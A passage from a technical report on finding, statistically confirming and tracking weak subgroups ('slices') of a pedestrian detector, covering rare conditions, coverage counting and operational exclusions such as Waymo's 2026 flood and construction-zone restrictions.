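| Dataset | Records | Basic search, mean size of top five | Basic search, groups that pass | Full method, mean size of top five | Full method, groups that pass |
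|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 199,523 | 25 | 1 of 5 | 6,753 | 99 of 100 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 27 | 0 of 5 | 6,492 | 77 of 100 |
| Bank | 45,211 | 22 | 0 of 5 | 311 | 22 of 100 |
| Credit | 30,000 | 24 | 0 of 5 | 1,506 | 38 of 100 |
| Approval | 690 | 29 | 0 of 5 | None | 0 of 41 |

The basic search returned groups close to the minimum size of 20, and only one of its 25 groups passed the test, as one would expect if the search mainly collected unlucky samples. The test discarded nearly every group on the smallest datasets, but a group can also fail there because there is too little data to confirm it.

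The number of random subsets limits how finely the test can measure small p-values. With 1,000 subsets, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.001, but when Siegl and colleagues test 100 groups, the threshold for the smallest p-value is about 0.0001. Unless at least eleven groups pass together, each needs a p-value of zero, meaning that none of the 1,000 subsets was as bad as the group. Even then, the true probability could be 0.002. A team with 200 slices would need many thousands of draws per slice to apply a threshold of 0.00025 reliably.

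### Robust subgroup lists

SSD++, an algorithm by Proença and colleagues, corrects for multiple testing as it searches. It produces an ordered list of rules, each of which applies only to the cases that no earlier rule covers. At every step, it adds the rule that most shortens a combined description of the list and the data. A rule shortens the description of the data if the results in its group differ clearly from the average, but the rule itself adds length, and it adds more when there are many possible rules to choose from. Proença and colleagues prove that the net reduction in length is equivalent to a Bayesian test of the group against the whole dataset, minus a penalty for multiple testing. On 54 datasets, they found that the lists generalized better to new data than those from earlier methods.

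Because the groups do not overlap, the same misses can't appear under ten similar rules. But a rule loses its meaning outside the list. In a list that sorts 101 animals, the second rule is "does not breathe", and 93% of the animals it covers are fish, but only because the first rule has already removed all animals without a backbone. Similarly, if the second rule in a list for a pedestrian detector were "wet road", its miss rate would apply only to people on wet roads whom the first rule had not covered. Testers would have to calculate the rate for everyone on wet roads separately.

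### Why pedestrians from one drive are not independent

SubROC draws single rows at random, and Proença and colleagues assume that rows are independent. Driving data violates this assumption. The same person can appear in dozens of rows, and if the detector misses them in one image, it will probably miss them in the next. Different people in the same clip (a short continuous piece of a drive) also share the same light, rain and lens condition.

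Statisticians describe this with the within-clip correlation ρ, which is 0 if two results from the same clip are no more alike than results from different clips, and 1 if they are always the same. If n pedestrians come in clips of m people each, they contain about as much information as

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent pedestrians. At ρ = 1, every clip counts as one observation, however many people it contains.

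The correlation is also why the testers of the invented detector assigned whole drives to one half or the other. If they had split single images at random, 60 consecutive misses of one person would have been divided about evenly between the halves. The misses in one half would then have seemed to confirm those in the other, with a very small p-value, even though they all came from a single event.

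Separate drives down the same street can show the same broken street lamp, so testers should split the data by location if they want to draw conclusions about new streets. To draw conclusions about another city, they need recordings from that city.

A randomisation test like SubROC's can account for this structure if it draws whole clips or drives instead of single pedestrians. Testers can use the cluster bootstrap to get an interval around the miss rate. They randomly draw as many drives as the dataset contains, allowing repeats, and recalculate the miss rate. They do this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results. With only a few drives, this interval is unreliable too.

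### The invented slice after correction

The 400 people in the confirmation half who fit the description come from 80 clips with five people each. Assume a within-clip correlation of 0.3. The effective sample size is then

400 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 400 / 2.2 ≈ 182

The detector missed 80 of the 400, a rate of 20%. The usual 95% interval is the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

20% ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 182) ≈ 20% ± 5.8 percentage points

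The interval therefore runs from about 14% to 26%. If the testers had counted all 400 people as independent, it would have been about 16% to 24%.

The detector missed 920 of the other 9,600 people, or 9.6%. If the same correction applies to them, they count as about 4,360. To test the difference, the testers assume that both groups share the overall miss rate of 10% and calculate how much the two rates would vary by chance:

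√(0.10 × 0.90 × (1/182 + 1/4,360)) ≈ 2.3 percentage points

The observed difference of 10.4 points is 4.6 times its standard error. This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.000002, far below the limit of 0.00025 for 200 candidate slices.

The normal approximation makes this p-value too small for a sample of 182. The probability of at least 36 misses among 182 independent pedestrians with a miss rate of 10% is about 0.00006, which is still below the limit. Welch's t-test, the kind of test Slice Finder uses, estimates the variation separately in each group. It gives a difference of 3.5 standard errors and a p-value of about 0.00026, just above the limit. But it bases the slice's variation on the observed 20% miss rate, and a slice with an ordinary miss rate would vary less. The difference therefore remains significant after the correction, though by a smaller margin than the first calculation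 suggests.

The assumed correlation matters more than the choice of test. At ρ = 0.6, the 400 people would count as about 118 independent ones, and the probability from the direct calculation would rise to roughly 0.001, which exceeds the limit for 200 candidates. The testers should estimate the correlation from their own clips and check how many drives the 80 clips come from, because clips from the same rainy evening are not independent either.

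Correcting for 200 candidates is stricter than necessary. The testers tested only one description on the confirmation half, so the usual limit of 0.05 applies, and the slice meets it even at the higher correlation. They would need the stricter limit if they had tested 200 descriptions on that half and reported the worst.

### Measuring whether the same slice returns

To measure how far two searches agree on a slice, testers can use the Jaccard index, the number of members the two versions share divided by the number that belong to at least one:

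J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It is the same calculation as the IoU of two boxes, with pedestrians in place of pixels. Suppose the testers of the invented detector repeat their clustering with another random seed. They get a cluster of 280 people, of whom 120 were also among the original 300:

120 / (300 + 280 − 120) = 120 / 460 ≈ 0.26

Two random groups of these sizes, drawn from 10,000 pedestrians, would share about eight, giving an index of about 0.015. The agreement is much better than chance, but 180 of the original 300 pedestrians are no longer in the slice.

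The overlap index can be low just because the second search split a slice. If it divides a slice of 300 pedestrians into two halves, each half has an index of 0.5 with the original, although all 300 pedestrians are still in one half or the other. Testers should also report the share of the original pedestrians that returned, and check whether the rest are grouped together in another slice. The index also requires both slices to be drawn from the same set of pedestrians. To compare searches on different recordings, testers have to turn each slice into a rule or a small classifier and apply both to the same third set.

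A slice's membership can change between searches while its description stays the same. If most people in the second cluster also wear dark clothing on wet roads at night, both searches found the same condition but did not include exactly the same people. That difference does not affect the 20% miss rate, because labellers applied the written description to everyone in the confirmation half. An algorithm can also return exactly the same people each time while three engineers describe them in three different ways. For a decision about the ODD, a stable description matters more, provided that it is specific. Getting "poor visibility" twice would be weak evidence of a stable slice, because nearly any group of difficult pictures fits that description.

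### Changing the seed, the settings and the embedding

Clustering methods that start from random values can give different results on the same data, so an obvious check is to rerun them with different seeds. Slice Finder's rule search has no random component, so it returns the same list every time whether or not its slices are real.

Three repetitions are too few to show that a slice is stable. In a different area of machine learning, *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025) reports an effect that pointed in the same direction for three seeds on several datasets but was centred very close to zero over 100 seeds. If each direction is equally likely, three seeds agree a quarter of the time. Similarly, a slice that returns in three out of three runs could have a true return rate as low as 37%, which would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). If it returns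 in 20 out of 20 runs, that lower limit rises to 86%.

The number of clusters is another arbitrary choice. Users tune it in CB-SLICE, which clusters a classifier's errors by concept. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that some of the resulting slices reflect noise, so they rank slices by how close together the members lie and how much the classifier's wrong answers agree, with a penalty for small slices. Agreement between wrong answers would not help rank slices of missed pedestrians, because every miss is the same wrong answer.

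A slice's error rate can depend heavily on the search settings. Yu and colleagues varied the settings of MCSD, their search for compact groups with high loss, on portraits of blond people, which the classifier labelled correctly 76.4% of the time. When they raised the requested slice size from 0.5% to 30% of the data, accuracy in the slice ranged from 19.2% to 67.7%. MCSD found a slice with below-average accuracy each time, but reporting only one of these figures would overstate how precisely the search had measured the weakness.

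Yu and colleagues also changed the network that computes the embeddings:

| Network for the embeddings | Accuracy in the slice, blond | Accuracy in the slice, not blond |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, vision transformer | 33.8% | 75.7% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 29.3% | 71.7% |
| ResNet-50 trained on labelled photographs | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| All portraits in the category | 76.4% | 98.2% |

They conclude that MCSD works with different networks, and the table supports this. However, they did not report how many portraits the slices shared. Three different groups of portraits could have similar accuracies, so the table cannot show that MCSD found the same slice with each network.

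The tests of GH-ESD, which scores written failure hypotheses, have the same gap. Zhang and colleagues used a collection of photographs with planted weaknesses to compare three language models for writing the hypotheses, and Precision@10 stayed between 0.67 and 0.69. Precision@10 varied more with the model that matches hypotheses to images. It was 0.71 with GPT-4o, 0.69 with Qwen2.5-VL and 0.51 with SigLIP, which only compares embeddings. Their verification step gave similar results over a broad range of thresholds. These figures measure average performance, and the hypotheses behind them could differ from one run to the next.

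On the main benchmark, the hypotheses from general knowledge and those from the images had a pattern overlap of only 14%. Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage because the two sources complement each other. The low overlap also suggests that a team using only one source would have ended up with a rather different list of weaknesses.

### Other recordings and other cities

A new sample of data is a harder test than a new seed, because chance patterns in the old sample do not carry over. Chung and colleagues ran Slice Finder on 1/128 of their census data and compared the slices it found with those from the full set. The two sets of slices covered largely the same people, with an agreement score of 0.88, equivalent to a Jaccard index of about 0.79.

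That is high for a sample of roughly 230 people, but the largest slice, married people, made up nearly half of the dataset, so it is easy to find again. A slice with 3% of the data would have about seven members in that sample. The small sample was also part of the full set, so the two searches were not independent.

Small slices are generally less reliable. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026), a paper on models that predict patients' risks, warns that estimates for small subgroups may not be reproducible across data splits. It recommends re-estimating each subgroup's error on independent data and checking how the overall pattern changes without the smallest groups. Both checks would also work for a pedestrian detector.

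For driving models, the natural way to repeat the test is with data from another city. Testers can rerun the whole search there to see whether the same condition emerges, or apply the existing slice description and measure the model's miss rate on matching data. The second option needs less data but answers a narrower question. If the miss rate in the new city is ordinary, the original slice may have depended on something local that the description omits, such as dim street lamps.

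No published study appears to have repeated a slice search on driving data with different seeds, embeddings or cities to measure whether it finds the same slices. The closest evidence comes from everyday photographs, in which VISLIX and the older ConceptSlicer found the same three groups of car-detection errors. A manufacturer therefore has to measure the stability of its own slices.

### After retraining

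Retraining can make a slice disappear by improving the detector, but it can also change slices without any improvement. Training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order, so two versions trained on the same data give slightly different confidence scores. With a threshold of 0.5, a pedestrian whose score falls from 0.51 to 0.49 becomes a miss. If the search clusters embeddings from the detector's internal features, retraining changes those embeddings too, so the clusters can move even where the misses stay the same.

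Average accuracy may not change when accuracy on a slice does. Yu and colleagues added images to a classifier's training data and retrained the classifier three times. Adding images chosen to match the slices that MCSD had found raised accuracy in the weakest annotated group from 37.8% to 59.8%, while adding the same number of random images raised it to 42.4%. Accuracy over all portraits stayed between 95.3% and 95.4%. Performance on a slice can also change unintentionally. When Chen and colleagues fixed one error slice, performance also improved on other slices that overlapped with it.

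Testers should therefore keep the written descriptions of confirmed slices and measure those slices again for every new version. They also need to run a new search, because the old descriptions cannot reveal weaknesses created by retraining. Chung and colleagues suggest looking for these directly by subtracting the old model's loss from the new model's loss for each sample and searching for slices where the difference is high.

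When two model versions run on the same recordings, testers should compare the results pedestrian by pedestrian. Suppose the old version misses 80 of 400 pedestrians in a slice and the new one misses 60. The difference could come from 45 pedestrians that only the new version finds and 25 that only the old version finds. If retraining had only reshuffled the misses, these two numbers should be about equal. A gap this large has a p-value of about 0.02 if all pedestrians are treated as independent, but about 0.11 if the changes within a clip are as strongly correlated as the misses in the invented example. In that case, the drop in the miss rate from 20% to 15% would be too uncertain to declare the slice repaired.

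## Judging conditions with few or no test samples

The testers could confirm the slice in the invented example because their data contained hundreds of people in dark clothing on wet roads at night. With only five such people, no search would have reported the slice. A list of error slices may omit fog because the detector works well in fog or because the test data contain almost nobody in fog, and readers cannot tell which from the list alone.

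### How searches drop rare conditions

The minimum group size in a rule search removes rare conditions before anyone sees their results. In the discovery half of the invented example, SliceLine's default minimum of 1% would drop any group with fewer than 100 pedestrians.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a detector on 24,650 annotated people in BDD100K, and it found 65% of them. Only 22 of these people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, and the detector missed 17 of them, or 77%. A search with a minimum slice size of 1% would have discarded this condition because it contains fewer than 247 people. The problem is not visible in the overall miss rate either, because leaving out all 22 people changes that rate by less than 0.05 percentage points.

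The 1,000 frames in Hüger's study included only two tagged as night and three with glare. Hüger's risk score gave night the second-highest weight, but weighting cannot select scenes that are not in the data. Hüger therefore recommends reporting, with each result, which risky conditions have too little data.

### What an error-free result shows

Suppose a detector misses a share p of the people in some condition. The probability that it finds all of n independent people is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

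(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same "rule of three" for side effects that never occurred in a drug trial. If the invented detector misses none of 30 people, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 10%, the same as its average miss rate. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 people without a miss.

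These numbers assume independent samples. Suppose the invented test data contains 30 people in fog and the detector found them all. If they come from six clips of five people each, with the same within-clip correlation as before, they count as about 14 independent people, and the limit rises to about 20%. Even with no misses, the detector could be as weak in fog as on the confirmed slice.

A small sample can more easily show that a detector performs badly in a condition than that it performs well. In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector missed 17 of 22 people, which gives a 95% interval of 55% to 92% for the miss rate if the people are independent. This is enough to identify a weakness but not to say how severe it is. Herd and colleagues had only one example of a truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it, so almost any miss rate remains possible for that condition.

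Testers therefore need three verdicts. A condition is reliable if the upper limit is below the highest miss rate the safety team accepts, and weak if the lower limit is above it. Otherwise it is undetermined, even if the detector made no errors. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, apply the same reasoning to a medical model. They found no detectable difference in missed cases between patient groups, but attributed this to small samples rather than concluding that the model served all groups equally well.

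### Counting the combinations

Conditions multiply quickly when testers combine them. Aich, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *What to Test Next*, use eight dimensions to describe the tests of a driving model:

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Weather | Clear, rainy, foggy, snowy |
| Sky | Clear, cloudy |
| Time | Day, night |
| Surroundings | City centre, suburb, construction zone, highway |
| Road surface | Dry, wet, snow |
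| Road layout | Intersection, no intersection |
| Traffic | Sparse, dense |
| Question type | Five types, such as describing the scene or assessing hazards |

This gives 3,840 combinations, which would need 115,200 samples at 30 per combination. The last dimension is included because the models under test are vision-language models that answer questions about traffic scenes. Without it, 768 physical conditions remain, which would need 23,040 samples.

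Even these totals assume that testers can collect the same number of samples for every combination. Testers would have to annotate about 336,000 people to find 300 in fog at dawn or dusk, at the rate they appear in the BDD100K data.

Testers can shorten the list by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. For ten properties with two values each, *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) gives six tests that together include every pair, whereas covering every full combination would take 1,024. *Leveraging Combinatorial Testing for Safety-Critical Computer Vision Datasets* (Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2020) uses this coverage to identify which data to collect next. However, covering pairs can miss a weakness that requires three conditions at once, such as dark clothing, a wet road and night, and one sample per pair is too few to measure a miss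 rate.

Testers can also remove combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues did this for an aircraft collision-avoidance system and reduced the number of combinations by about 60%. They count a combination as covered once it contains a single data point, and stress that coverage does not guarantee correct behaviour.

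### SliceScorer ranks the gaps

Testers cannot fill every gap, so they have to decide which to fill first. SliceScorer, a formula by Aich and colleagues, ranks untested combinations using a table of results from tested ones. Their table had 2,950 examples, with at least ten per combination, so it covered at most 295 of the 3,840 combinations.

The score multiplies a rarity term by a neighbour-failure term. For the rarity term, SliceScorer calculates how often each value, such as "foggy" or "night", occurs in the table. It multiplies the eight shares to estimate how common the combination is, which gives q, and then calculates

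rarity = (1 − q^0.6)²

A small addition to every count keeps q above zero when a value never occurs in the table.

For the neighbour-failure term, SliceScorer converts the words describing each combination into an embedding. It finds up to five tested combinations with the most similar descriptions, ignoring any with a similarity below 0.3. It multiplies each neighbour's error rate by its similarity and keeps the highest result, up to a maximum of 0.8:

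neighbour weight = 1 + min(highest value of similarity × error rate, 0.8)

score = rarity × neighbour weight

Suppose an untested combination has q = 1/1,000, and its worst neighbour has a similarity of 0.9 and an error rate of 50%. The rarity is 0.97, the neighbour weight is 1.45 and the score is 1.40. If the combination were a hundred times rarer, the score would rise only to 1.45. Rarity therefore does little more than break ties, while the neighbour weight can range from 1 to 1.8.

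The experiments agree with this calculation. Removing the rarity term changed the published scores for missed risk and diversity by less than 1%. Removing the neighbour term increased the missed risk at 500 recommendations by 12% for one model and 6% for another.

SliceNav is the larger system built around this formula. A language model interprets a developer's request, such as "foggy highway", and chooses which steps to run. It can summarise known failures, rank gaps, add new conditions, retrieve or generate images, and test the model on them. SliceScorer always does the ranking. When Aich and colleagues repeated each of 15 requests ten times, SliceNav's lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.96, compared with 0.03 for a language model alone using a summary of the table.

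Repeatable recommendations are easier to audit, but testers still have to check the data that SliceNav collects. In one run, it found no samples for 225 of the 240 foggy-highway combinations. Its top two recommendations were for intersections, but the images it retrieved covered only two combinations, neither at an intersection.

### Tests on three driving models

To evaluate the rankings, Aich and colleagues built a separate reference table from about 329,000 examples in 15 datasets. They measured the error rates of three driving models, WiseAD, DriveMM and Cosmos-Reason2-2B, in each combination. Their main score, regret, is the average error rate of the worst K combinations minus that of the K combinations a method recommends, so lower is better. They compared SliceScorer with Slice Finder and SliceLine, which they had to adapt because both tools normally search only tested data:

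| Model | Recommendations | SliceScorer | Adapted Slice Finder | Adapted SliceLine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiseAD | 500 | 0.562 | 0.510 | 0.515 |
| WiseAD | 1,000 | 0.385 | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| WiseAD | 5,000 | 0.026 | 0.076 | 0.030 |
| DriveMM | 500 | 0.349 | 0.319 | 0.288 |
| DriveMM | 1,000 | 0.211 | 0.181 | 0.154 |
| DriveMM | 5,000 | 0.013 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Cosmos | 500 | 0.485 | 0.442 | 0.392 |
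| Cosmos | 1,000 | 0.311 | 0.245 | 0.252 |
| Cosmos | 5,000 | 0.015 | 0.053 | 0.019 |

At 5,000 recommendations, SliceScorer missed 65% less failure risk than the adapted Slice Finder on DriveMM and 71% less on Cosmos. It missed only 4% and 17% less than SliceLine on those models. At 500 and 1,000 recommendations, both older tools had lower regret than SliceScorer on all three models. Aich and colleagues accept the higher regret because SliceScorer's recommendations were generally more diverse.

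The results at 5,000 recommendations are hard to interpret because only 3,840 combinations exist. SliceScorer probably recommended nearly all of them, since its diversity score (the average share of dimensions on which two recommended combinations differ) is 0.620, and a list of all 3,840 would score 0.621. Slice Finder's diversity score is identical to four decimal places at 1,000 and 5,000 recommendations on every model, which suggests that its list stopped at 1,000. If so, the 65% and 71% mostly reflect the difference in length between the two lists. A team that could test only 500 combinations would have found more failures with either of the older tools.

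Aich and colleagues also added conditions outside the original ODD, such as tunnels, dusk and sun glare, which produced over 91 million combinations. SliceScorer then did hardly better than random selection. On DriveMM, its regret at 5,000 recommendations was 0.1827, compared with 0.1830 for random selection. The reference table probably had data for so few of these combinations that almost no recommendation could score.

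### Assumptions behind the ranking

SliceScorer treats the eight dimensions as independent, although they are not. Rain usually comes with clouds and wet roads, but the formula scores rain under a clear sky like any other untested combination. One of SliceNav's top two recommendations for construction zones was a rainy night with a clear sky. Aich and colleagues defend this assumption as a practical approximation for sparse data, and it has little effect on the ranking because the rarity term is so weak. Testers still need to remove implausible combinations themselves and remember that a condition that is rare in the table can be common on the road.

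A more serious problem is the assumption that similar words imply similar risk. Two descriptions that differ only in "day" and "night" share most of their words, but the camera images are very different. Taking the worst neighbour's result is cautious when a similar condition has already caused failures, but it misses conditions that are harmless alone and harmful together. For example, a detector may work in low sun and on wet roads but fail when the sun reflects off a wet road.

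The labels add uncertainty. One model assigned the scene labels and had to choose a value even when the picture was unclear. Another wrote questions and answers for datasets that had none, and a third judged whether the driving models' answers were correct. A single wrong scene label puts an example in the wrong combination, so if each of the eight labels were correct 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 66% of the examples would be in the right combination.

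Four experts checked the labels of 100 examples. On average, two experts gave the same verdict 83% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.24:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These figures imply a chance agreement of 77%, which is typical when nearly all verdicts are the same, presumably "correct" here. The low kappa therefore means that the experts seldom agreed on which labels were wrong, not that most labels were wrong. This makes the check weak evidence of the labels' quality.

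As with the wheelchair tags, wrong labels matter most in rare conditions. Herd and colleagues' data contained 4,242 people in clear daylight, and the detector missed 35% of them. Mislabelling 1% of these people as being in fog at dawn or dusk would have lowered the apparent miss rate for that condition from 77% to about 50%.

### Collecting data, borrowing evidence or excluding the condition

Collecting data is the only option that measures the detector's performance in the condition itself. It makes most sense for conditions that the vehicle will meet often or cannot avoid. But *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps* notes that collecting enough real data is slow, depends on chance and can be dangerous. Testers can improve their chances of recording fog by driving when it is forecast. They can also generate images, but good results on artificial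 fog don't show that the detector copes with real fog.

Borrowing evidence from similar conditions saves time. Herlihy and colleagues estimate a small group's result partly from groups that share one of its attributes. For fog at dusk, this would mean using results from fog at other times and from dusk in other weather. In their medical data, the method was much more accurate than direct measurement for groups of 25 or fewer. However, the estimate can hide an unusual group. *More with Less* (2026), a study of survey statistics, warns that pulling small groups' estimates towards the average introduces bias for groups that truly differ from it, and those are the groups a safety team most needs to find.

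Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much evidence from one condition should count in another. In their example, a vehicle has driven without failure in winter and will drive in the same city in summer. If the assessors are 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. Each additional winter scenario helps less than the one before.

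This argument works from harder conditions to easier ones. Test data more often includes plenty of clear days and little fog, and good results on clear days do not justify confidence in fog. Bad results can carry over to harder conditions, though. If a detector fails in light fog, testers have good reason to expect failures in dense fog.

The cautious choice is to exclude an untested condition from the ODD until there is enough data. Herd and colleagues consider either exclusion or further testing justified for fog at dawn or dusk. Exclusion is most justified when failures could be severe and the condition is rare enough that the vehicle remains useful without operating in it, although exclusion also has drawbacks. The vehicle must also be able to recognise the condition. Exclusion cannot protect against a condition that nobody has listed, and Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees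 are only as complete as their list of conditions.

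## Turning a confirmed slice into an exclusion

Once testers have confirmed a slice, the manufacturer may want to keep the vehicle out of those conditions. In the invented example, the detector misses one in five people in dark clothing on wet roads at night, but the vehicle cannot avoid encountering people in dark clothing. The manufacturer would instead need to exclude a condition that the vehicle can recognise and that covers most of the same misses.

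### Tests for a usable exclusion

A usable exclusion passes five tests:

1. Engineers can state it in words or measured quantities.
2. The vehicle or its operator can observe it before or during the drive.
3. The vehicle can leave the condition safely if it begins during a trip.
4. It covers most of the slice's failures.
5. It costs a share of operation that the operator can accept.

The first test is stricter for a vehicle than for a labeller. The labellers in the invented example called a road wet if they saw reflections or standing water. A vehicle needs a sensor reading and a limit, such as a certain amount of rain per hour, which will not pick out exactly the same roads. The testers therefore have to measure the miss rate again using the vehicle's definition.

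The second test rules out any condition the vehicle can observe only through the detector that fails. A rule such as "stop when a person in dark clothing is nearby" would take effect only after the detector found that person, so it would not help the people the detector misses.

Whether the vehicle can leave an excluded condition safely depends largely on when the condition becomes known. A map shows before the trip which roads are freeways, and position and date give the time of sunset, so the operator can plan around both. Rain, however, may start halfway through a trip, and the vehicle then has to keep driving in it until it reaches a safe place to stop. Stopping beside a dark, wet road is also risky. The detector must therefore still work tolerably well in the excluded condition until the vehicle can stop safely.

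The last two tests conflict, because a broader condition covers more failures but also excludes more driving. Statistics cannot determine how much driving is worth giving up for a given reduction in misses. The safety team and the operator should agree on their limits before they compare candidate conditions, or they may adjust the limits to suit the condition they prefer.

### Conditions a vehicle can avoid and people it cannot

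Weather, light and road type describe where and when the vehicle drives, which the operator can control. Clothing, skin colour and age describe the people it meets, and nobody can control that:

| Property that defines the slice | How the vehicle could know in time | Suitable as an exclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Night, low sun | Clock, position and direction of travel | Yes |
| Road type | Map | Yes |
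| Rain, fog | Forecast and sensors | Yes, if the vehicle can stop safely when it begins |
| Roadworks | Map, if somebody planned and reported them | Partly |
| Person hidden by a parked van | Not before it detects the person | No |
| Clothing, skin colour, age | Not before it detects the person | No |

Many slices found in driving data belong in the last two rows. Gannamaneni and colleagues reported weaknesses on BDD100K, Cityscapes and RailSem19 that concerned occlusion, dark skin, youth and picture sharpness. Their method takes its properties from a description of the ODD, which can include properties the vehicle must handle and cannot avoid, so a slice it finds may not be usable as an exclusion. Gannamaneni and colleagues call such slices actionable because developers can collect more data or give existing samples more weight when they retrain the model.

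Place and time can stand in for some properties of people. Children are more common near schools at the start and end of the school day, so an operator could avoid those streets at those times, though its vehicles would still encounter children elsewhere. A stand-in can also be unacceptable even if it works statistically. If a detector missed dark-skinned people more often, avoiding the districts where many of them live would reduce misses, but it would deny those people the service because of the manufacturer's fault.

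### Night and rain as a proxy

A proxy condition is one that the vehicle can observe in operation and that stands in for one it cannot. For the invented slice, the testers consider "night and rain". The clock gives the first part, and the sensor that controls the wipers can give the second. They then divide the confirmation half by both the proxy and the slice:

| Group in the confirmation half | Pedestrians | Misses | Miss rate |
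|---|---|---|---|
| Night and rain, in the slice | 320 | 64 | 20% |
| Night and rain, not in the slice | 880 | 116 | 13.2% |
| Other conditions, in the slice | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| Other conditions, not in the slice | 8,720 | 804 | 9.2% |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

The proxy covers 1,200 pedestrians and 180 misses. It includes 64 of the slice's 80 misses, so it covers 80% of the slice's failures. If an exclusion removes n of N pedestrians and m of M misses, the miss rate that remains is

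(M − m) / (N − n) = (1,000 − 180) / (10,000 − 1,200) = 820 / 8,800 ≈ 9.3%

The manufacturer would give up 12% of all encounters with pedestrians to lower the miss rate from 10% to 9.3%. The number of misses would fall by 18%, but removing 12% of encounters at random would cut it by about 12%.

Sixteen slice misses remain inside the ODD. The slice includes only people on wet roads at night, so these misses occurred on roads that were still wet after the rain had stopped. The operator could cover some of them by extending the exclusion for a while after each shower. Excluding "night and wet road" would cover all 80, but the vehicle would have to measure how wet the road is and would lose more driving time.

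Much of the benefit in the table is unrelated to dark clothing. If the detector missed people on rainy nights at the 9.2% rate of the largest group, it would miss about 111 of the 1,200. It misses 69 more, and about half of these extra misses are people outside the slice. Everyone is harder to detect on rainy nights, which is a better argument for the exclusion than the slice alone.

The share of encounters is also only a rough measure of how much service an exclusion would remove. If the vehicle meets half as many pedestrians per hour on rainy nights as at other times, 12% of encounters corresponds to about 21% of driving hours. An operator would want to know the share of hours, trips and revenue affected, and these figures would have to come from operating records because test drives may not follow the same schedule.

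These figures assume that the vehicle always recognises the condition. Suppose it recognises only nine in ten encounters on rainy nights and wrongly reports a rainy night in 5% of all other encounters. The exclusion then covers 72% of the slice's misses instead of 80%, and it removes about 15% of encounters instead of 12%. The testers should measure both kinds of mistake with the production sensor and choose the proxy on the discovery half, as they did with the slice.

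### Correlation, cause and fragmented domains

A proxy has to occur together with the misses reliably enough in operation, but it does not have to cause them. Exclusion is therefore less demanding than retraining, where engineers who misjudge the cause may collect the wrong images.

The overlap between proxy and slice can differ between cities, though. In the invented data, 80% of the slice's pedestrians were out while rain was falling. In a city with short showers and roads that dry slowly, the share might be only half. The same exclusion would then cover about half of the slice's misses, even with the same detector. The proxy's coverage therefore needs to be measured again in each new city.

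Knowing the cause can also make an exclusion less restrictive. Suppose that most of the misses on rainy nights occurred on streets without lamps. Excluding only unlit streets on rainy nights would then cover most of the misses and still let the vehicle drive in the lit centre. Testers can check this by comparing miss rates on lit and unlit streets, on both rainy and dry nights. If unlit streets are just as bad on dry nights, excluding all rainy nights rules out lit streets where the detector works, while still allowing the vehicle onto unlit streets in dry weather, where the detector fails.

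A detector with many weaknesses would need many exclusions. Five independent exclusions of 12% each would remove 47% of encounters, and ten would remove 72%. Overlap between exclusions would reduce these totals, but the share of trips lost could still be larger than the share of encounters lost. A vehicle can complete a trip only if every part of it lies inside the ODD, so two minutes on an excluded road could rule out a 20-minute journey.

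The pieces that remain also have more borders. On a showery evening, a vehicle with a rain exclusion may have to stop and resume several times, and every stop is a manoeuvre that can go wrong. An exclusion can also shift risk as well as remove it. A taxi barred from the freeway may take city streets, where it meets more pedestrians. The manufacturer should therefore estimate the risk of the replacement driving as well as count the misses that the exclusion removes.

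### Waymo's exclusions in 2026

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, repeatedly narrowed the conditions in which its taxis could drive in 2026. It reported the faults behind these changes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The faults were revealed by incidents on the road rather than by slice discovery, and they concerned driving behaviour as well as perception. The restrictions still show how an exclusion works in practice.

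The first concerned flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on 20 April an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Perception had therefore worked at least in part, and the failure was in the vehicle's response. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its vehicles from driving at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems.

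This exclusion uses weather and location as a proxy for flooded lanes, because both are known earlier. Waymo could not simply exclude flooded lanes, because a vehicle may detect the flooding only when it gets there, and the fault was in how the vehicle then responded. The proxy also keeps vehicles off many roads that turn out to be dry.

NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the letter acknowledging the recall, treats the restriction as an interim remedy. The agency asked Waymo for an amended report describing the final remedy, so in this case it did not accept a narrower domain as a finished repair.

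The second fault concerned construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 systems and gives the sequence of events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviewed the events and restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures |
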